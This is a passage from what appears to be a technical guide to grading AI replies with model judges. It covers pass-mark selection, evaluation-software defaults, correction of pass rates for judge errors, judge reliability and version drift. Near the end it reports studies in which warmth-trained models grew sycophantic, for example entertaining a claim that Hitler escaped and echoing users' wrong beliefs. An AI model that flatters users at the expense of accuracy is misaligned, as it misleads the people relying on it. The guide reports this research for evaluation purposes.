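| Judge | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The judge accepted about 54 answers at every target. Any lower cut-off let in so many wrong answers that accuracy fell below 90%. The classifier's scores were continuous, so its cut-off could be moved in small steps.

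The judge's scores were still fairly well calibrated. On average they differed from the share of right answers by 0.07, compared with 0.22 for the classifier. But a judge that gave every answer 0.81 would be perfectly calibrated on this test and couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling the classifier's scores cut its calibration error to 0.006. Rescaling can't help a judge in the same way, because answers with equal scores would still have equal scores afterward.

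The judge in this study was a 2-billion-parameter model grading its own answers, and over 98% of the questions came from one reading-comprehension dataset. A current judge would almost certainly do better. But with any judge, having few possible scores limits how finely a cut-off can be set, and the crowding described in "Writing the criteria and choosing a scale for each" makes this worse. For example, the refund assistant's consistency score has only 11 possible values, so cut-offs of 0.71 and 0.80 give identical verdicts.

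A cut-off can also stop working when the questions change. On six other datasets, the model answered only 65% of questions correctly. With the cut-off left at 0.5, 88% of the answers the classifier accepted were correct, down from 95%. Alves and Vermeersch then chose new cut-offs using the new answers. At the 95% target, the classifier accepted 20.7% of them, about a third of its earlier share. They attribute the drop to the lower accuracy and to a shift in the scores, but their data can't separate the two effects.

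The shop would face the same problem if its labelled replies were worse than its everyday ones. In the labelled set, 40% were unacceptable. Suppose the figure in daily use is 10%, and the judge makes mistakes at the same rates. Among 200 replies, a cut-off of 0.7 would then give 9 false fails and 6 false passes, and 0.8 would give 36 and 2. If each false pass counts as five false fails (r = 5), the weighted totals are 39 and 46, so 0.7 is now the better choice. It is sensible to collect extra bad replies to learn more about them, but the evaluator has to allow for their larger share before setting the cut-off.

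Choosing and testing a cut-off on the same answers can flatter it as well. When Alves and Vermeersch chose cut-offs on nine tenths of the answers and tested them on the remaining tenth, the classifier still met its targets. A simpler method that reads only the text, set for 97%, reached 94.2%, or almost twice the intended rate of errors. ("Checking that the verdicts can be trusted" covers how far chance can move such figures.)

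### Defaults in evaluation software

Many developers never choose a cut-off, because their software already has one. Six widely used products handle the matter differently.

Promptfoo's *Assertions & metrics* describes a test as a list of checks, all of which must pass by default. If the user sets a threshold for the whole test, the software instead compares it with a weighted average of the checks' scores, which can override the verdicts on single checks. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* describes a general-purpose judge that returns a score and its own pass-or-fail verdict. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* lists a cut-off of 0.5 for four ready-made checks, including one for whether an answer is relevant.

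DeepEval's *Introduction to LLM Evaluation Metrics* gives every metric a cut-off of 0.5 and implies that a reply must pass all of them. Users can exempt a metric by marking it as "flaky" or removing its cut-off. The software then reports the metric's score but doesn't use it to decide whether the reply passes. DeepEval's *Flags and Configs* explains what happens when a metric malfunctions.

OpenAI's *Graders* uses a pass mark of 0.5 for its example judge. OpenAI is withdrawing these graders, and its *Deprecations* scheduled the evaluation service to end on 30 November 2026. OpenAI recommends Promptfoo as the replacement.

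Microsoft's *General purpose evaluators* covers evaluators in its Azure cloud service that score qualities such as coherence and fluency. Google's *Evaluation Criteria* documents its Agent Development Kit (ADK), and Databricks' *Scorers and LLM judges* documents the evaluation tools in MLflow, an open-source project. A dash in the table means the rule is unclear.

| Software | Scale | Default cut-off | Several criteria | Failed judge call |
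|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Usually 0 to 1 | None for the general judge, 0.5 for four ready-made checks | All must pass, or a weighted average if the user sets a threshold for the test | Counts as a fail |
| DeepEval | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | All must pass, apart from exempted metrics | Can stop the run, or is skipped and reported if the user ignores errors |
| OpenAI graders | 0 to 1 | 0.5 in the example | Combined by a formula, only in reinforcement fine-tuning | Output that isn't a number scores 0 |
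| Microsoft Azure AI evaluators | 1 to 5 | 3 | — | — |
| Google ADK | 0 to 1 | None overall, 0.7 to 1.0 in examples | A cut-off for each criterion, with yes/no questions averaged inside it | — |
| MLflow on Databricks | Pass/fail, true/false, numbers or categories | No common one | — | — |

These rules can change whether a reply passes. If the shop enters its three cut-offs in Promptfoo as separate checks, only reply 3 passes. If someone then adds a threshold of 0.75 for the whole test, Promptfoo uses the equally weighted average instead, and all four replies pass.

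If the user sets no threshold for Promptfoo's general judge, a reply passes whenever the verdict is "pass", even with a score of 0. If the judge returns only a number, any score above 0 passes. A developer who moves a number-only grading prompt from OpenAI's graders to Promptfoo could find that replies scoring 0.3, which used to fail at a threshold of 0.5, now pass. Setting a threshold explicitly prevents this.

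In ADK, a criterion's score is an average, so it can hide a serious fault. The judge answers each yes/no question several times, the software takes the majority answer, and the score is the share of questions answered "yes". One example in the documentation sets the pass mark at 0.8, so the insulting reply that scored 0.80 on the shop's politeness questions would pass. ADK's example for unsupported claims also uses 0.8, which allows two false sentences in a ten-sentence reply.

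The pass rate depends on how failed calls to the judge are counted. Suppose the call fails for 10 of 200 replies and the judge passes 152 of the other 190. The pass rate is 76% if the failed calls count as fails and 80% if the software skips them. Counting them as fails is safer for a live assistant, since nobody has checked those replies. In a test, it lowers the assistant's pass rate because of a fault in the judge. The evaluator should run the failed calls again and report any that still fail separately.

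Promptfoo lets users reverse a check, for example to require that a reply does *not* apologise. If the call to the judge fails, Promptfoo correctly counts the reversed check as a failure, because reversing the error as well would turn it into a pass.

### Whether any default is justified

DeepEval's cut-off of 0.5 and Azure's 3 out of 5 are both the middle of the scale. Neither company's documentation supports its cut-off with labelled outputs or the consequences of errors. This is unsurprising, because each cut-off has to apply to both medical summaries and jokes.

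A pass mark of 0.5 is right only if the score is the true probability that an output is acceptable and a false pass is exactly as bad as a false fail. In that case r = 1, and the rule p > r / (1 + r) gives 0.5. Judge scores for politeness or coherence aren't probabilities of this kind, and for most businesses one mistake is worse than the other.

A pass mark of 0.5 is usually too lenient because judges tend to give high scores. With DeepEval's default on all three criteria, replies 1, 2 and 3 from the refund assistant pass, and reply 4 fails only because its consistency score is 0.40. In Alves and Vermeersch's larger test, the judge accepted most of the wrong answers at 0.5. Almost all answers also passed when scored by the model's stated confidence, and 82% of those that passed were correct, compared with 80% of all answers scored.

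DeepEval now also offers scoring by Jev, a model that returns calibrated probabilities instead of text. Calibration meets one of the two conditions for a pass mark of 0.5, but a calibrated score can still separate good outputs from bad ones poorly. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, Laya, another model of this type, was very well calibrated but could accept only 0.2% of answers at the 95% target. Nobody had trained it on the test's datasets, and its makers might get better results by doing so.

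Google's examples use different pass marks. The ADK documentation uses 1.0 for calling the right tools and 0.8 for matching a reference answer. Google's *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, a tutorial about a customer service agent, uses 0.8 and 0.5 for the same two measures. Both may be reasonable as illustrations, but a developer who copies either one is using pass marks that weren't chosen for their product.

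Cut-offs also don't carry over between scales. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* lists graders that score from 0 to 1 alongside Microsoft evaluators that score from 1 to 5. A cut-off of 0.5 would pass every output on the 1-to-5 scale, and a cut-off of 3 would fail every output on the 0-to-1 scale. MLflow can run DeepEval's metrics, but its example uses a cut-off of 0.7 instead of DeepEval's 0.5, so the same score on the same metric could pass in one tool and fail in the other.

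A default pass mark is useful for checking that the software runs, but it needs to be replaced with one chosen using labelled replies before anyone relies on the verdicts.

### What a pass mark throws away

With a pass mark of 0.75, replies that score 0.74 and 0.10 both fail. A developer who improves the worst replies from 0.10 to 0.70 sees no change in the pass rate, although customers would notice the improvement. If many replies score 0.74, a trivial change in wording can make the pass rate jump.

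Detecting an improvement also takes more replies with a pass rate than with an average score. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a new version of the assistant raises every score by a small amount, d, measured in standard deviations. With n replies, the average score rises by d and has a standard error of 1 / √n, so it rises by d√n standard errors. If half the replies pass, the pass rate rises by about 0.40d and has a standard error of 0.5 / √n, so it rises by only about 0.80d√n standard errors. Detecting the change equally well with the pass rate would take about 1.57 times as many replies, or about 2.9 times as many if 90% of replies already pass.

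OpenAI similarly recommends that graders used for training give scores that change gradually, because a pass-or-fail mark doesn't show which small changes help.

The best-known argument about this loss concerns whole families of models. In 2022, researchers led by Jason Wei reported "emergent" abilities, which appeared in larger language models but not in smaller ones. As models grew, accuracy on some tasks stayed near zero or at chance level, then rose sharply. This worried people who wanted to predict what the next model could do.

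Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way of scoring had produced many of these jumps. If a model has a probability p of getting each token of an answer right, and the answer has L tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly p^L. An output that must meet ten criteria follows the same formula:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average share of criteria met | Chance of meeting all ten |
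|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

The middle column rises by the same amount at each step. The right-hand column barely moves at first and then shoots up, although the underlying progress is identical. (The calculation assumes that the criteria are independent.)

When the team replaced all-or-nothing marking of GPT-3 models' arithmetic with the number of token changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. More test questions revealed that even the small models' accuracy was slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two measures, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the correct option was the model's top choice. The team also made abilities seem to appear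 suddenly in image models by choosing a harsh measure.

Wei replied in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful to them than an answer that is further off. His point applies to the refund assistant, since a deadline that is nearly right can still lose a customer the refund. A jump in the share of usable outputs matters to users even if the model's underlying improvement was gradual.

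*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a certain value, even with gradual measures. So harsh scoring explains many sudden jumps in performance, but probably not all of them.

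A pass rate near zero is weak evidence that an assistant is far from good enough, so the shop should check the average scores before giving up on it. Storing every score lets the evaluator apply a new cut-off later without running the judge again.

The shop can keep some of the lost information in the verdict by using two cut-offs. Of the 200 labelled replies, 62 score 0.9 or more and pass, and another 62 score below 0.7 and fail. Staff read the 76 in between. If they judge those correctly, only 8 verdicts are wrong (2 false passes and 6 false fails), compared with 30 for the best single cut-off.

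## Checking that the verdicts can be trusted

A judge can pass a reply that staff would never send and fail one that they would. Because of these mistakes, the share of replies a judge passes usually differs from the share that are acceptable. An evaluator can find out how far the two differ in five steps:

1. Have people label a sample of replies.
2. Count the judge's false passes and false fails on each criterion.
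3. Correct the reported pass rate for those mistakes.
4. Add error bars.
5. Repeat the check whenever the judge or the rubric changes.

### Labelling a sample

Staff should label real replies from the assistant, one criterion at a time, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two people should label some of the same replies. If they can't agree on which ones are polite, their labels can't be used to check the judge's verdicts on politeness.

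A small random sample may contain too few unacceptable replies to show how often the judge catches them. If 10% of replies are unacceptable, a sample of 200 will include only about 20. A judge that catches 12 of those 20 might catch anywhere from 39% to 78% of all unacceptable replies. Staff may have to keep labelling until they have found enough. Searching only among replies the judge failed would miss every false pass.

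A second judge can't replace the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded material in their comparison. Asking one judge several times doesn't help much either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had a small judge vote on which of two responses was better. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because it mostly repeated the same mistakes.

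### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of acceptable replies that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of unacceptable replies that it fails. Suppose staff have labelled 100 replies of each kind:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 acceptable replies | 95 | 5 |
| 100 unacceptable replies | 40 | 60 |

The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. It agrees with the staff on 155 of the 200 replies, or 78%. If 90% of the replies had been acceptable, it would have agreed with the staff about 92% of the time, so an agreement figure is of little use unless the reader also knows what share of the replies was acceptable.

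*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, provides a real example of a strict judge. The judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, but nearly all its mistakes were false fails, often of answers that were correct but lacked detail. It passed 62% of the answers, compared with 72% for the human raters. The published figures give a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97.

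### Correcting a pass rate

The replies a judge passes are a mixture of good ones it recognised and bad ones it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 80% of the assistant's replies, the true rate of acceptable replies is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. At that rate, 727 of 1,000 replies would be acceptable. The judge would pass 95% of those (691) and 40% of the other 273 (109), for a total of 800, which matches the 80% pass rate.

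The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to judges and showed that the uncorrected rate is too high for poor systems and too low for good ones. The judge in this example overstates true rates below 89% and understates those above. It would report 92% for an assistant whose true rate was 95%, and only 95% for a perfect one.

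### Where the correction breaks down

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often. When it is small, the formula magnifies every error in its inputs. At 0.10, for example, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by ten points.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled replies as on the new ones. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) shows how the correction can fail when the rates differ. It used error rates from a full set of material to correct a judge's accuracy on easier subsets, and 30 of the 35 corrected figures came out above 100%.

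Comparing two systems is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's. A shop that compares an old assistant with a new one should therefore label replies from both.

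Fiedler prefers a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = acceptable share of the labelled replies + λ × (judge's pass rate on new replies − judge's pass rate on labelled replies)

The multiplier λ is small when the judge is poor. Suppose staff accept 70% of the labelled replies, the judge passes 78% of those replies and 80% of a larger batch, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is then 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.71, or 71%. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly placed Gemma ahead, but the estimated lead of 14.9 points was still too large.

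Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because, unlike simpler relatives of PPI++, it still works when the share of good replies differs between the labelled set and the new batch. If the shop added extra bad replies to its labelled set, it should use this older formula, which relies on sensitivity and specificity. PPI++ is safer if the shop labelled a plain random sample of the same assistant's replies.

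### Mistakes on several criteria

When a reply must pass every criterion, the judge's wrongful fails add up (see "Combining the criteria into one verdict"). If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good replies on each of three criteria, and the mistakes are independent, only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86% of good replies pass and the other 14% fail. To wrongly fail only 5% of good replies overall, the judge could wrongly fail only about 1.7% on each criterion.

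Suppose a reply must pass all three criteria, and each criterion wrongly fails 5% of good replies. If these mistakes always fell on the same replies, 5% of good replies would fail overall, and if they never fell on the same replies, 15% would. The mistakes probably overlap somewhat because of the halo effect, in which a grader's impression of a reply on one criterion influences its scores on the others.

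The rule makes false passes rarer. A judge that misses 40% of inaccurate replies would pass 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 36% of those that were inaccurate but otherwise good, and fewer of those that were also rude. An evaluator therefore needs sensitivity and specificity for the final verdict, to correct the pass rate, and for each criterion, to help find which part of the rubric to fix.

### Error bars for a release bar

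Suppose the shop's release bar is 95%, and staff accept 190 of 200 randomly chosen replies. That is exactly 95%, but another 200 replies would probably have given a slightly different result. A simple way to work out the error bar is to add two passes and two fails:

adjusted rate = 192 / 204 = 0.941

standard error = √(0.941 × 0.059 / 204) = 0.0165

95% interval = 0.941 ± 1.96 × 0.0165, or about 91% to 97%

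An assistant that gets one reply in eleven wrong could produce this result. With 1,900 passes in 2,000, the interval would be about 94% to 96%. For the whole interval to be at or above the shop's release bar, the assistant needs 197 passes in 200.

This calculation treats every verdict as correct. When a judge gives the verdicts, the error bar has to include the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge that passed 80% of replies scored 1,000 of them. Ignoring its mistakes gives an interval of about 77% to 82%, which excludes the corrected rate of 73%. Lee and colleagues' method, which also allows for having only 200 labels, gives about 64% to 82%. If the same judge passed 190 of 200 replies, the corrected rate would be 100%, with an interval that starts at about 90%, so the shop could not tell whether the assistant meets a bar of 95%.

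If staff had used those 200 labels on randomly chosen replies and ignored the judge, they would have estimated a true rate of 73% to within about 6 points either way, compared with 9 points using the judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected rate can be more precise than an estimate from the same number of hand labels, even with unlimited replies for the judge to score. For an assistant with a true rate of 95%, the threshold under their formula is about 96%.

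None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. For a release decision near 95%, a few hundred hand labels may well be better evidence than thousands of verdicts. The shop still needs the judge to check individual replies, since staff can't read them all.

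### Which criteria judges score reliably

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested judges with a model that exam boards use for graded questions. The graded response model assumes that each text has a true quality, θ, which nobody observes directly. The chance that a judge gives the text a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

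Here β_k is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring k or higher, and α is how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality. If β₄ is 0.5, a text with a quality of 0.5 has a 50% chance of scoring at least 4. A text with a quality of 1.5 has an 88% chance if α is 2, but only 62% if α is 0.5. Scores from a judge with the lower α therefore reveal much less about quality.

The team gave each judge four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The model estimates a single quality for each text from all four scores, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Reliability is then

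reliability = variance of the estimated qualities / (that variance + average squared uncertainty)

At 0.7, a common minimum in psychological testing, 70% of the variation comes from differences between texts and 30% from measurement error. Seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave these results:

| Criterion | Material | Reliability, range | Judges reaching 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
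| Relevance | News summaries | 0.83–0.93 | 7 of 7 |
| Coherence | News summaries | 0.84–0.94 | 7 of 7 |
| Consistency with the article | News summaries | 0.55–0.91 | 3 of 7 |
| Correctness | Assistant responses | 0.54–0.76 | 3 of 7 |
| Coherence | Assistant responses | 0.40–0.68 | 0 of 7 |
| Understandability | Conversations | 0.34–0.53 | 0 of 7 |

(The paper's text calls reliability on the news summaries high throughout, but its own table has four judges below 0.7 on consistency.)

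Coherence passes easily on summaries but fails on assistant responses, so a good result for a criterion on one kind of text doesn't carry over to another. Some of the low figures may reflect the material or the scale more than the judge. If nearly every response is coherent, there is little variation to detect. Understandability had only two possible scores, which limits how much information each score can carry. When the team scored three other conversation criteria on five levels instead of three, reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. Seven levels brought no consistent further gain.

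The judges are well behind current models, so the method is more useful now than the figures. The method also doesn't test whether the scores are right, since a judge that scored every reply by its length would still count as extremely reliable.

### Correlation and agreement

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with people. Three trained annotators and 54 models scored each of 1,994 answers 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched a reference answer. A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 did. The team then measured agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and 27 of the 36 judges agreed with the annotators about that closely or more closely.

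The other nine show why correlation isn't enough, since a judge can correlate closely with people and still always be too harsh. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 below people every time. Its correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45. This is a serious fault for a shop with a cut-off, because a judge that takes 0.10 off every accuracy score turns a cut-off of 0.80 into one of 0.90. Reply 3 from the refund assistant, with 0.85, would then fail.

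Harshness lowers a judge's kappa, but so does leniency. Two judges can have the same kappa even though one makes mostly false passes and the other mostly false fails, so the evaluator still needs sensitivity and specificity. The study covered only accuracy against a reference answer, which is probably one of the easier things to judge.

### Recalibrating scores from a few labels

If a judge is consistently harsh or lenient, the evaluator can convert its scores to the scale people use. The simplest conversion is a straight line. For example, if the labels show that human score = 0.5 + 0.8 × judge score on a scale of 1 to 5, a 4 from the judge becomes 3.7.

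*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares two ways of correcting a judge's scores, a straight line and a small neural network that can fit curves. The uncorrected judge was off by 0.71 points on average. With as few as 100 labels, both methods brought the average score to within 0.08 points of the reference. On individual items, the two were about equal at 100 labels. With 1,500, the network's typical error was 0.32 points, while the line's was 0.36 and had stopped improving long before then.

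The test used an artificial judge. Morandi built a curve into its errors that no straight line could fit, so the network was bound to do better once it had enough data. The test also used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones. The result for 100 labels is more useful, because few shops will label 1,500 replies for each criterion. Both methods assume that the labelled items resemble the new ones and that neither the judge nor the human standard has changed since the labelling. Morandi also warns that if the slope of the line is probably below about 0.3, the judge's scores hardly vary with quality, and the evaluator should fix the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores.

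Correcting the judge's scores with a straight line of positive slope never changes which of two replies scores higher, so for a single pass-or-fail decision it has the same effect as moving the cut-off. With the line above, requiring a corrected score of 3.5 is the same as requiring 3.75 from the judge. Recalibration can correct for a judge that is too harsh, but it can't fix cases where the judge ranked a good reply below a bad one.

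### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can also decline to give a verdict when it is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a system that limits the share of errors among the verdicts it gives. The judge first marks an answer as right or wrong from its own knowledge, and the system measures how uncertain the judge is. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web, the judge tries again with the results, and the system checks its uncertainty against a second threshold. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains and leaves the answer for a person.

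The system sets its thresholds using labelled examples. For each candidate pair of thresholds, it counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate (a Clopper–Pearson bound). It chooses the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this limit below the target. With a target of 5% and 95% confidence, 59 accepted verdicts without an error would be enough. With one error the system would need 93, and with two errors 124.

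On four sets of factual questions, the system kept to its target error rate and gave verdicts on more answers than a judge restricted to one of the two modes. On one set, with a target of 20%, the largest judge accepted about 45% of its verdicts without searching. A 20% error rate is far too high for refunds, and a stricter target would mean more abstentions. The judges had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so a current model would probably abstain less.

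The guarantee holds only if the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones and, strictly, only if the thresholds were fixed in advance. Trying many pairs of thresholds and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely, so the paper includes a stricter version that accounts for this. The limit covers false passes and false fails together, so a shop that is most concerned about false passes should calculate a separate limit for the replies its judge passes. It would also replace the web search with a lookup of the returns policy and the customer's order.

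### Replies close to a cut-off

Reply 2 from the refund assistant has a politeness score of 0.55, which is the average of four 3s and a 4 converted to a 0-to-1 scale. The standard error is 0.05. Cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.60 are each one standard error from the score, so five ratings are too few to tell whether the reply belongs above or below either one.

More ratings would reduce the uncertainty, but the evaluator has to fix their number in advance. If a reply has a 40% chance of passing each time, and someone runs the judge up to three times, stopping at the first pass, the reply will pass 78% of the time.

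The better remedy, described in "Setting the pass mark", is for staff to read the replies that score between two cut-offs. The range between the cut-offs should cover the scores at which staff and the judge often disagree in the labelled sample. If there are too many of these replies to read, the shop can fail them all on criteria where a false pass does real harm and pass them on the others.

### When the judge changes

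A pass rate can change even if the assistant hasn't, because a company has updated the model used as the judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several judges score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on the main set of proposals. If the assistant's scores follow a bell curve and 80% of its replies pass, a shift of that size would cut the pass rate to about 54%. Qwen 3.6, however, was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which would raise the same 80% pass rate to about 88%.

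In the most worrying case, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score after an update to Mistral-Small. It still wrote a sensible, specific explanation for each score, so someone reading its comments might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly fixed it, and the same version could still tell good code from bad. An evaluator therefore has to test a new version with the rubric it will use and the kind of reply it will score.

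Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 calls to the judge. Both versions score a fixed set of labelled texts, some good and some flawed, and the evaluator asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell texts apart? | Over half the scores are identical, or good and flawed texts score almost the same | Don't use it |
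| Has the order of the texts changed? | The versions agree on the order less than each agrees with itself on a second run | Keep the old judge, or score everything again |
| Has only the general level moved? | Over 10% of texts change sides at the cut-off | Recalibrate |

They chose these limits after seeing some of their data, so a team should treat the limits as a starting point. When they applied the test to the two GPT versions, it pointed to recalibration. Recalibrating cut the share of proposals on which the versions gave opposite verdicts from 33% to 19%.

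Changing the rubric can matter more than changing the model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, replaced one Gemini judge with another, then separately gave the original judge a stricter prompt. The scores here run from 0 to 1:

| Criterion | Change with the new model | Change with the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.064 | −0.152 |
| Correctness | −0.008 | −0.120 |
| Coherence | +0.022 | −0.092 |
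| Complexity | +0.050 | −0.043 |
| Verbosity | +0.072 | +0.025 |

The average correctness score hardly changed with the new model, but 30% of the individual scores changed. A steady average therefore doesn't prove that the same replies still pass.

To tell whether the judge or the assistant has changed, Li keeps a fixed set of human-labelled replies and regularly has the current judge score some of them. If the scores on these replies move, the judge has changed. If only the scores on new replies fall, the cause is the assistant or the questions customers are asking.

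An evaluator who checks repeatedly for changes needs a statistical test designed for continuous monitoring. An ordinary test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check. When Li reran an ordinary test after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for a test designed for continuous monitoring. With 200 labelled replies, the continuous monitoring test detected the new Gemini model in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another.

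A shop can avoid much of this work by keeping the same version of the judge where the provider allows it. When it has to change versions, it should run both on the same stored replies and measure sensitivity and specificity again, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the judge for a change in the assistant.

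## When raising one score lowers another

Making the refund assistant friendlier may make its answers less accurate. The shop then has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for a friendlier reply, because a list of criteria doesn't specify this.

### Warmer models that made more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, tested whether training models to be warmer makes them less accurate. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts or meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. "Warmth" here includes empathy, informal language and validating the user's feelings, as well as politeness.

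Each original model and its warm version then answered questions with checkable answers.

| Questions | Average increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other disinformation) | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 points |

Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points overall, from original rates of 4% to 35% depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats it. All four task averages are below that range, so the lower figures are the ones to use.

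In an example from Oxford's summary, a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. An original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and added that many people believe he did escape.

The gap widened when the question included a sentence expressing sadness, with warm models making 11.9 points more errors than the originals. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user was admiring or deferential. It also widened, to 11 points, when the user stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France. A shop that tests its assistant only on calm, neutral questions would therefore miss some of the extra errors, since people asking for refunds are often upset and sometimes wrong about the policy.

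Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop of 8.6 points for the smallest model. Their replies were shorter, but the increase in errors was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

In the most important check, the team trained "cold" versions of three of the five models on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and unemotional replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'.

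### The same conversations with no change of tone

Training a model on new examples, whatever their tone, can damage abilities that the examples don't exercise. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) therefore included a model trained on the original replies, a comparison missing from the *Nature* experiments.

They drew 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and used them to train three models of about 8 billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on the original replies, another on warm rewrites, and a third on replies whose tone depended on the subject: direct for facts and mathematics, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medical and legal questions, and warm for personal troubles.

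This table averages the changes over the three models, in percentage points.

| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −13.3 | −8.0 | −6.0 |

On average, training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on warm ones, and more harm in mathematics. But the results varied widely. On GSM8K, the original replies lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 27 points and made almost no difference to Qwen3's. Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between the training material, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which consist mostly of single questions.

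To reduce the mismatch, they built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Some came from the practice sections of the tests, including GSM8K and MedQA, so it isn't surprising that those scores held up. But TriviaQA and TruthfulQA weren't among the sources, and no model lost more than 4 points on either.

Matching the tone to the subject helped most with honesty. On MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true, scores rose by an average of 2 points with matched tone and fell by 15 with warmth everywhere. Matched tone also made Llama slightly less likely to echo the user's opinion, which it avoided 9.6% of the time instead of 3.7%. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, the models trained to be warm everywhere did as well or better. This experiment had no version with plain replies, so it can compare the two tone policies but can't show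 how much either one lowers scores relative to plain replies.

### Does the cold comparison answer the objection?

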